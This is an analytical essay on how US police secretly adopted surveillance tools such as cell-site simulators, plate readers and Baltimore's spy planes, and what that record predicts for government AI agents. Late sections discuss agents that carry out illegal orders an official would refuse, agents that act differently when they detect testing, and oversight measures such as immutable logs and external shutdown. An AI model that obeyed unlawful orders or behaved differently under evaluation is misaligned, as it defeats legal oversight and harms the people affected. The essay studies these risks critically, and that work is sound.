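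*Law Enforcement Privilege* (Wexler, 2025) examines a courtroom privilege that lets prosecutors use the results of an investigative method while refusing to tell the defence how it works, if a judge agrees that disclosure would ruin the method. Federal courts have mentioned it in more than 1,100 opinions over about forty years. Wexler argues that it made the FBI's nondisclosure agreements effective. No court should enforce a contract to disobey a judge, but the privilege gave police a lawful reason to refuse to disclose. The 2012 order in Rigmaiden's case supports her argument.

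This kind of secrecy also delays rulings on whether police need a warrant, since judges cannot decide a question that no defendant knows to raise. Joh points to prosecutors who gave up cases. In St. Louis in 2015, they dropped more than a dozen charges against three robbery defendants the day before an officer was due to testify about a suspected simulator. Disclosure lets judges rule on the question, but they may still side with the police, as they did with plate readers. Drivers could challenge the cameras from the start, but Bloch-Wehba reported in 2021 that courts had consistently held that using them was not a search.

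### Why some tools stayed

The forecasting programmes in New Orleans, Los Angeles and Chicago all ended within about nine years. Simulators, plate readers and AT&T's phone-record searches have lasted much longer.

Outside money does not explain the difference. It helped most of these tools start but left some of them vulnerable. Chicago gave up its scores and Los Angeles PredPol rather than pay for them, while Hemisphere continued with other federal money.

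Shared data networks are a stronger cause, since no single council controls them. Crump describes a face-recognition system that a regional police data agency in San Diego built with a Justice Department grant. EFF and a team of investigative reporters revealed it in 2013, when officers had 178 tablets that could run it. The officials who oversaw the agency had been only dimly aware of the system, and they responded with a policy that limited when officers could use it and required them to delete photographs within 24 hours. By February 2015 the system had about 800 registered users from 28 law-enforcement agencies. The growth is hard to measure because one figure counts tablets and the other counts users, but exposure clearly did not stop it. The new rules may have made the system easier to defend.

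Agencies also keep tools that their staff rely on in daily work. Police replaced their Harris simulators because investigators depended on being able to locate phones. Los Angeles officers did not rely on PredPol in that way, so they lost little when the department stopped using it.

Companies can make leaving harder by controlling the data. Joh's example is ShotSpotter, which regards the gunshot records its sensors produce as its own property. Its chief executive compared releasing them through records requests to "taking someone else's Netflix subscription". The ACLU warns that cloud services let companies control police equipment remotely in real time after it is installed, and *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies* describes suppliers racing to build the dominant platform for police data. This control ties a department to a supplier more than to a method. New York's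 police left Palantir despite the dispute over their analysis, but they replaced it with similar software. ICE would find it harder to leave AT&T, because no other company has AT&T's call records.

Courts that excuse past use because police acted in good faith, as Maryland's highest court did in the Copes case, play a smaller part. Such rulings mean police lose little by using a tool before judges have considered it. The rulings do not authorise future use without a warrant, and some courts refuse to excuse past use on this ground.

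A simpler explanation for why some tools lasted is that they worked. A simulator reliably finds a phone, and a plate reader reliably finds a car, but nobody could show that Chicago's list prevented a shooting. We cannot tell from these cases whether tools lasted because they were useful or because they were entrenched, since the ones that lasted were both. A better test would be a tool that police could not give up even though it had failed a proper evaluation, but none of the eight clearly qualifies.

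### Whether exposure made the tools useless

Police most often defend secrecy by saying that criminals will evade a tool once they know about it. Manes (2020), in *Secrecy & Evasion in Police Surveillance Technology*, calls this the anti-circumvention argument. He concludes that the law now allows far more secrecy than the argument justifies, which harms democratic oversight and perhaps the police themselves.

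The tools in the table mostly support him. Agencies were still using cell-site simulators and Hemisphere, AT&T's phone-record search program, a decade after the press had described them. Some suspects were already changing phones before the press reports, and Hemisphere could trace the replacements.

Wexler gives the best counter-example, an FBI hacking tool that identified computers visiting websites devoted to child sexual abuse material. Someone leaked it on Reddit, and within twelve hours developers had fixed the flaw it exploited, so it no longer worked. Simulators and plate readers are harder to counter. A software company can close a flaw for every user with one update, but a suspect who learns about simulators has to stop carrying a working phone, and one who learns about plate readers has to stop driving or change cars. Spyware such as Paragon's is much closer to the hacking tool,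 so the government has a stronger case for hiding exactly how the spyware breaks into a phone, though not for hiding that ICE bought it.

Continued use is imperfect evidence that publicity did little damage, because police might keep buying a tool that catches fewer people than it once did. No study has compared how often cell-site simulators or phone-record searches succeeded before and after exposure. Agencies have the figures that would answer this, and an agency that believed publicity had done serious damage would have good reason to publish them.

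Wexler proposes that judges look at how carefully police guarded the information before the dispute. If an agency shared a manual with dozens of other forces without strict controls, a judge should be sceptical that showing it to one defence lawyer would do harm. If the agency did guard it well, the judge could order the lawyer to take equal care. This test would have weakened the FBI's case for keeping the wording of its agreements secret, since every police force that signed one had a copy. It would still protect a hacking tool that only a few agents could access.

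### What the record leaves out

The table includes only tools that someone found. An agency may have used others for twenty years without anyone outside knowing, and their absence makes exposure look quicker than it is. Suppose police adopted ten secret tools in 2015, reporters discovered six of them after an average of five years, and the other four are still hidden in 2026, after eleven years. A researcher who could see only the six would report an average delay of five years. The average for all ten is at least 7.4 years, and that minimum rises every year the four stay hidden.

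Other omissions make secrecy look more common than it is. Departments reject many tools, and a rejection seldom makes news. Chicago's police turned down Palantir, and the FBI decided against using Pegasus. Reporters uncovered both decisions while investigating the purchase of the same products elsewhere or earlier. Nobody has counted the police chiefs who turned down a sales pitch, or the councils that approved a tool after an ordinary public debate.

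Eight cases are too few to support percentages, and several overlap. The FBI's agreements account for much of the secrecy about cell-site simulators at dozens of police forces, so that secrecy is closer to the result of one decision than of dozens. All eight cases are American, and other countries may buy the same tools under different rules. Vancouver police confirmed in 2016 that they had used a simulator. Denmark's parliament voted before its police could use Palantir's software, while police in New Orleans used it without a council vote.

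Some tools spread openly and became just as hard to remove. American police adopted body cameras amid national attention and public pressure to reform, with help from federal money. By 2016 most large agencies in one survey had adopted them or intended to, according to Balkinization (2018), a legal blog. Many departments had few rules on when officers should record or who could see the footage. In 2017 Taser offered every American police department free cameras, software and storage for a year, after which departments had to pay or return the cameras. Publicity did not keep departments from becoming dependent on the cameras, because officials and much of the public wanted them.

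### Baltimore's surveillance planes

Baltimore comes closest to an experiment, because its police ran the same kind of surveillance twice, once in secret and once in public, with the same contractor and donors.

Stanley (2016) wrote for the ACLU that from January 2016 a small plane belonging to Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company, photographed Baltimore for up to ten hours at a time. Police could use the pictures to trace a car or pedestrian backwards from a crime. The Houston philanthropists Laura and John Arnold paid for the programme. Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site, reported that the Police Foundation, a research group, had helped arrange the money in return for reviewing the programme. Between 15 June and 18 August the plane made 64 flights, and its images contributed to police briefings in 105 cases.

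Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the flights that August, about seven months after they began. Officials at first said the flights would continue despite public resistance (Fortune, 2016). By January 2017 the programme was not operating, and a review by the foundation, now the National Policing Institute, called for a more rigorous evaluation (National Policing Institute, 2017).

In December 2019 Police Commissioner Michael Harrison announced a second attempt, this time in advance. The police held one public meeting and moved the rest to Facebook when the pandemic began. On 1 April 2020 the Board of Estimates, which approves city contracts, voted for a six-month pilot. Arnold Ventures, the Arnolds' philanthropic organisation, covered the initial $3.7 million. The aircraft would photograph about 90 per cent of the city for around twelve hours a day, weather permitting, at a resolution that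 showed each person as a dot. Analysts would follow the dots to and from shootings, armed robberies and carjackings, and could match them with footage from street cameras and plate readers.

Community activists were able to sue on 9 April, before the planes had flown, only because the police had told them about the planes. They lost in the trial court and before a three-judge appeals panel, but on 24 June 2021, less than 15 months after they sued, the full appeals court ruled for them by eight votes to seven (ABA Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules*). In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held that looking at the data was a search, because it let police deduce private facts from the whole of a person's movements, and that the police needed a warrant. The law also favored the activists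 more than it would have in 2016, because the Supreme Court had restricted warrantless access to phone location records in 2018.

Public approval did not ensure that the police followed the rules they had announced. Harrison had told the Board that the contractor would delete unused images after 45 days, and the city's lawyers told the courts much the same. Auditors from the Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University's law school that the police had invited to check the pilot, found that the contractor had kept every image for the first three months. After that it still kept most of them, because a single police request led it to save all of that day's images. In January 2021 the police and the contractor deleted all but 14.2 per cent, citing the audit as one reason. Nobody had audited the 2016 flights in this way.

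The open pilot also produced evidence about whether the planes helped. CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program* reported that police closed 24 per cent of the cases with aerial evidence and 18 per cent of those without it. Only 107 of the 874 cases had aerial evidence, and the planes flew only in daylight, when there may also be more witnesses, so the comparison may overstate how much they helped. RAND (2021), whose research Arnold Ventures also funded, said it would need to study all crimes and investigations before it could estimate the effect on the city. The University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support* (2020) described some support for the flights in a survey of almost 850 residents, so public knowledge did not necessarily lead to public opposition.

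The planes had already stopped flying when the appeals court ruled. The pilot ended on 31 October 2020 with mixed results, a new mayor who opposed it took office in December, and the Board cancelled the contract the following February. The city then argued that the lawsuit no longer mattered. The court disagreed because the police still held images and reports from about 200 cases, roughly 150 of them open.

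## What the record predicts for government AI agents

The earlier cases support five predictions about how American police forces and federal agencies will adopt AI agents. Each has a deadline and a result that would refute it. Direct evidence is limited because most AI products that police have bought wait for an officer's instruction at each step. But in June 2026 Cellebrite, whose software extracts data from phones, announced that state and local agencies in North America could buy Genesis, an agentic tool for "real casework".

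### How agents will arrive

By the end of 2028, most American police forces that use an AI agent will have got it through an add-on, a free trial, a grant or a shared purchasing contract, without an open tender that described the agent. Palantir gave New Orleans its software, Los Angeles was using PredPol for free by 2019, and San Diego police signed up for a free pilot of Flock Nova.

AI tools are already spreading this way. Axon sells them largely to police forces that use its cameras and Tasers. Its bundles started at $99 per user a month and reach $549 with the AI package (Covering Companies, *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push*, 2025). Axon's *2025 Annual Report* reports about $750 million in bookings for that package in its first full year. In Renton, Washington, the council added AI software by extending the city's Axon contract for ten years at $1.56 million, an increase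 of about $700,000 (Kent Reporter, *Renton Police Department will get more AI technology*, 2025). Police in Lakeland, Florida, have applied for $10.67 million in state grants towards an Axon upgrade (LkldNow, *LPD proposes 1.2 million dollar annual increase for additional AI tools*).

Some of these sales involve no competitive bidding at the local level. Fort Bend County, Texas's agreement with Axon (2025) states that bidding rules do not apply because the county bought through a purchasing cooperative, which offers contracts that many local governments can use. Baltimore's spending board approved an Axon deal without seeking other bids, although a rival, Motorola Solutions, told the board it could save the city $50 million. Council president Zeke Cohen voted against the deal and told The Banner, a local news site, that he did not accept that the city had "too much already invested with this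 vendor" to look elsewhere.

A researcher could test the prediction by choosing 100 police forces at random from those that use agents and asking for their purchasing files. If more than half had published a tender that described the agent, the prediction would be wrong. A council vote alone would not refute it, because Renton's council voted when it was considering only one supplier.

### Who will reveal them

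Through 2028, records requests, lawsuits and leaks will reveal more about the AI agents police use in investigations than police will disclose voluntarily. San Diego offers the best evidence so far, because the city had a surveillance ordinance and an alert public. Police signed the Nova contract while residents and council members were questioning their use of Flock's plate readers. The lieutenant who oversees such technology told Axios the department would not have had to notify the public even if it had started using Nova. The chair of the city's privacy board said a product the police class as exempt "never gets to us".

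Agencies are more open about agents for office work. Federal civil agencies must list their AI uses, and the Pentagon itself announced Google's agents. Even for ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's hacking software, part of the plan was on a public website.

Counting news reports would miss any agent that nobody has discovered. A better test would compare a police force's published list of tools with its suppliers' account records. If auditors did this in 20 cities and found nearly every agent on the lists, the prediction would be wrong.

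### Disclosure in criminal cases

By the end of 2030, a defendant's demand for evidence will produce the first detailed public account of how a police AI agent worked on a case. Kerron Andrews's lawyer got a detective to explain the Hailstorm in court, and Daniel Rigmaiden identified the cell-site simulator that federal agents had used to find him. Defendants have an advantage over reporters because prosecutors who defy a judge's disclosure order may be barred from using the evidence.

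This is the weakest of the five predictions. Criminal defence did little to expose plate-reader searches, which reporters found in logs. Defence lawyers in New Orleans learned of Palantir's role from the press. No widely reported criminal case has yet depended on an AI agent's records. Many defendants will plead guilty before anyone asks about the software. An agent that only suggests leads may never appear in the evidence, as happened with Hemisphere. Immigration arrests often lead to no criminal trial.

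The prediction would be wrong if the first detailed account came from an auditor, a reporter or a leak. It would also be wrong if states required police to disclose their AI agents routinely, which would be better for defendants.

### What will follow exposure

When the public learns of a controversial agent, the agency will more often write new rules or change suppliers than give up the method. The Justice Department responded to publicity about simulators with a policy on their use, and police replaced their Harris simulators with another company's.

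The most recent evidence comes from license plate readers. Fresno's council has approved Axon readers to replace Flock's despite residents' objections (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). In Longmont, Colorado, the council voted 5–1 in December 2025 against expanding its Flock contract, after hours of public testimony about privacy and surveillance. It later approved a contract with Axon, and the speed of that decision surprised many residents, the local magazine Yellow Scene reported.

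Some places have stopped using a tool altogether. San Diego's council voted to shut off the city's plate readers, and police in Manchester, New Hampshire, dropped Draft One. The prediction would be wrong if, among the agents exposed by the end of 2028, more than half were no longer in use two years after exposure and nothing similar had replaced them.

### Votes on renewal

Police forces that need a regular vote from elected officials to keep an agent will drop agents more often than forces that do not. Pima County's supervisors voted on an Axon extension only because of its size, and they rejected it. But a vote does not guarantee removal. Sacramento renewed its Axon contract in November 2026 for $17.7 million, including AI video tools (Wu (2026), in *Sacramento’s $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools*).

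Voting rules also matter. Los Angeles police dropped Flock in July 2026 and then arranged a pilot of Axon's plate readers. In October the city council voted nine to six to veto the pilot, but a veto needed ten votes, so it went ahead (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*).

Long contracts give elected officials fewer chances to vote on them. Officials in Clackamas County, Oregon, proposed merging Axon contracts that expired in 2025 and 2026 into a single ten-year agreement. The county could leave on 30 days' notice if the contract was not funded, so elected officials would still have some control through the budget. But a commissioner could serve two full terms without voting on the contract itself.

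Agencies also drop tools without a vote, as Chicago did with its risk scores. A fair test would compare removal rates by the end of 2030 in police forces with and without regular votes. If the rates were about equal, the prediction would fail. A higher rate where votes are required would support it only moderately, because councils that require votes may have been more sceptical from the start.

### Updates in place of purchases

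The past could be a poor guide to AI agents because buying or upgrading a cell-site simulator usually left paperwork, while an agency may get an AI agent in a software update at no extra cost.

In a 2025 post, Axon promised subscribers to its AI plan "any new capabilities as they're released". Axon's *AI Era Plan Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that officers could now ask their body camera aloud to look up a number plate or read out a suspect's description. Axon also planned a search of body-camera video for phrases such as "red backpack" and a tool that completes forms automatically. None of these functions is an agent by itself, but software that ran them in sequence without asking an officer each time would be one. More than 500 agencies began using Axon's voice assistant within months of its launch, on cameras their officers already wore.

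This makes it more likely that agents will arrive without a tender, but weakens the prediction that records requests will reveal them. A reporter who asks for new contracts will find none. The request would have to cover software settings, release notes or the agent's logs, and the reporter would need to know that they exist.

### Agents in place of officials

A plate reader records a car, and an officer decides whether to stop it. An AI agent could make a decision and carry it out, which might bypass officials who would have refused. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that AI could greatly increase a president's power. One president cannot supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, misread it or quietly resist. Software trained on the president's speeches and orders could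 check every memo for agreement with the president's views. Rozenshtein also expects AI to make it possible to enforce laws against every minor breach, although Congress set harsh penalties for some offences on the assumption that officials would pursue only the serious cases.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that human employees have reasons to refuse an illegal order. The law protects them from dismissal for refusing, and a later administration could prosecute them for obeying. They can also tell Congress or the press, as employees did with the Pentagon Papers. Agencies will probably design AI agents to keep secrets. These agents may also act before a judge can intervene, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards.

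The earlier cases give this argument mixed support. Human staff were a weak safeguard against secret surveillance. Baltimore officers used simulators for years without telling judges, and doubts inside the Drug Enforcement Administration did not stop Hemisphere. But staff did leave evidence that outsiders could use, including emails about Palantir's software in New Orleans and the testimony of the detective who operated the Hailstorm. If an AI agent takes over the work, there may be no worried emails from colleagues and no officer for a lawyer to question.

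Replying to Rozenshtein, DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that the greater change would come from information flowing up to the president, who could consult one model that draws on data from every department. Most current limits on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, suggests that Congress fund such a model only if it keeps the prompts, answers and logs that presidential records law requires. Unlike an order, a spending condition would not depend on the president's goodwill.

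*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require government AI agents to refuse illegal orders. Officials obey the law partly because courts can punish them. A court cannot imprison an AI agent, so an agent loyal only to its superiors, which the paper calls an "AI henchman", would obey the law mainly to keep them out of trouble.

Its clearest example is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the note, he could not sue the agent, because it is not a "person" under the relevant statute. The medical staff were deceived, and in a state with strong immunity he could not sue the state either. A court might still blame the official who gave the agent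 so much power, but the prisoner would first have to identify that official and prove fault.

A simpler answer would be to keep agents out of such jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of broad bans because agents could improve public services, governments may need trusted AI to monitor other AI, and rival countries may adopt agents anyway. These are good reasons not to ban agents from all government work, but they give much less support to letting an agent decide who gets medicine.

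It is also uncertain whether companies can build agents that reliably obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical limits. Rozenshtein notes that developers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. Agents may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so an agency could approve one that later breaks the rules.

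Even an AI agent that always obeyed the law would have solved only part of the problem with cell-site simulators. It would have refused to withhold evidence from the Baltimore judge who ordered the detective to answer. But until 2016 it would have found no clear answer in Maryland statutes or rulings on whether police needed a warrant for the device.

### Logs, publicity and refusals

An agent can record every search and message, which would give courts more information than they usually had about cell-site simulators. Cellebrite's *Agentic AI for Digital Investigations* claims that every output links to the evidence behind it. If that works, a defence lawyer could check an agent's reasoning more easily than a detective's hunch.

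Even when an agency keeps long logs of what an agent does, they can be hard to use. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that such logs are often repetitive and loosely structured. The same prompt can lead an agent to act differently each time, so an expert may be unable to reproduce what it did. Several agents may each handle one step, leaving no single record of which one caused an error.

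AI also gets far more public attention than phone trackers did in 2007, so reporters and lawyers will look for agents sooner. But people can worry about AI in general without knowing what their sheriff uses.

Suppliers sometimes refuse to allow certain uses, as Anthropic did, but the Pentagon's quick deal with OpenAI suggests that when one company refuses, the government may just switch to another. A company that has released a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot refuse. Rozenshtein gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, which the Department of Government Efficiency used to classify federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs.

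### Classified work

The earlier record is least useful for predicting how military and intelligence AI agents will come to light. Defendants rarely see classified evidence, public records laws exempt it, and no city council votes on the agents. Disclosure then depends on leaks, inspectors general and congressional committees, and the agents could make leaks rarer by replacing people who might leak.

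Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for this problem. Even a model's designers cannot fully explain why it reached a decision, and secrecy hides the operation from almost everyone else. In one of his scenarios, a military agent detects an intrusion into the electricity grid and disables the attacker's military networks within three minutes. The president hears about it at breakfast, and leaders in Congress find out later that day from CNN.

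The scenario is hypothetical, and the head of Army Cyber Command says the command's agents do not yet work unsupervised. If they start to, the prediction that outsiders will reveal more than agencies do may still hold, but only because agencies will reveal almost nothing.

### A hypothetical sheriff's office

Suppose a county board approves a five-year contract for body cameras and AI tools for its sheriff's office in January 2026. In March 2027, the supplier adds an AI agent for casework at no extra charge, and a lieutenant turns it on. When a deputy files a burglary report, the agent searches camera footage for the clothing a witness described and runs license plates through a shared network. It then ranks possible suspects and drafts a warrant application for a deputy to approve. The agent handles 40 cases a week and runs 30 plate searches for each, or 1,200 in total.

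The supplier and the lieutenant know about the agent on the first day, and the sheriff probably hears soon after. The county board does not, because it has nothing to pay and will not vote on the contract until January 2031. With a ten-year contract like Renton's, the next vote would be in 2036.

A judge receives an application to search a man's home. It states that investigators found his car near two burglaries. This is true because a deputy checked a result from an AI agent. The judge cannot see that the agent chose the man from 40 candidates, or why it ranked him first.

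The man's lawyer gets the case file in June. California's disclosure law would require the report to state that AI helped write it, but the law does not cover the searches. If the man pleads guilty in July, his lawyer may never ask about the searches. The other 39 candidates will probably never learn that the agent considered them.

In September a reporter gets a neighbouring town's plate-search log, the kind of record that exposed the immigration searches. The reporter notices about 31,000 searches by the sheriff's office since March, many in the middle of the night, and asks the office for the agent's records. The office answers in December. If the supplier deletes logs after 90 days, the records of the April search are already gone. In a state that exempts plate data from public records law, the reporter might never have got the town's log.

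The problem in this example can arise without anyone breaking a rule or signing a nondisclosure agreement. A careful sheriff could avoid most of it by telling the board in March and keeping the logs, but the contract doesn't require either step.

### What official guidance covers

*Careful adoption*, guidance from cyber agencies including the US National Security Agency (NSA), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never give an agent broad access to sensitive data, expand its powers gradually, and require human approval for high-stakes actions. A burglary investigation is sensitive and not low-risk, so the sheriff's agent would fall outside this advice. So would Genesis, which went on sale to police a month after the guidance appeared. The Pentagon's Agent Network, which suggests military targets, would too, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

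The Government of Canada's guide sets more requirements for the officials in charge. Each agent needs a named owner, and the department should pause the agent if the owner leaves and nobody takes over. Staff need a way to shut the agent down from outside its software. The agent must not be able to change its logs. The department should reassess the risks whenever the agent's tools, data, permissions or scope change. The guide also warns that busy employees may start to treat an agent's rankings as decisions, as the deputy in the example might.

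Both documents help agencies that want to run agents carefully, but neither gives a council the right to vote or a defendant the right to notice. Those rights would take legislation or a court rule.

### Measures and their costs

A state could void any contract term that stops police from answering a court, a prosecutor or an elected body. This would address the terms that led a Baltimore detective to withhold evidence about the Hailstorm. Some companies might refuse to sell, and the FBI might refuse to lend equipment, but judges could reduce that risk by examining sensitive details privately. State law could not bind federal agencies. Prosecutors could still ask to protect an investigative method, but a judge would decide, which is much better than settling the matter by contract.

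Elected officials could approve new functions as well as purchases. San Diego police classed Nova as exempt, and New York police put a walking robot under their policy for cameras. A law could require a new decision when an agent gains a source of data, a power to contact people or change records, or a new group of people to search. Suppliers would deliver these functions switched off, and someone outside the police would decide on exemptions. This would cause delays, as San Francisco's backlog of policies shows, and a small county might have nobody qualified to review quarterly updates. Limiting the rule to a few kinds of change would help, though suppliers and police would argue about which updates qualify.

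Police should keep an agent's logs for at least as long as the case file, beyond the control of the agent and the officers who use it. The vague reasons in plate-search logs and Draft One's missing drafts show why. Storage costs money, and the logs would hold sensitive details about victims and innocent people. For privacy reasons, Canada's guide advises recording the exact values an agent enters into a tool only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires it. Police investigations meet that condition, because a log that shows a plate search but not the plate would be nearly useless to the defence. Courts and auditors could see the full logs, with only totals and redacted entries made public.

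Defendants should receive a notice naming any automated tool that helped to identify or locate them, even if it supplied only a lead. Andrews waited about a year to learn how police had found him. Police will object, as they usually do, that disclosure helps suspects evade detection, but the notice need not explain how the tool works. Enforcement is a harder problem, since prosecutors would depend on police to tell them that a tool was used. Notice to defendants would also not help the 39 people whom the sheriff's agent considered and rejected.

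Finally, permission to use an agent could expire after two years unless elected officials vote to renew it. In Los Angeles, the plate-reader pilot went ahead with the support of only six of the fifteen council members, because opponents needed ten votes to stop it. Under an expiry rule, supporters would have needed eight votes to continue it. Short terms can cost more, since suppliers often discount long contracts, and a useful tool could lapse because a council voted late. A brief, one-time automatic extension would solve the second problem. Expiry works only if the police are able to stop using the agent, so the contract should also let them move their data and case records to another supplier.
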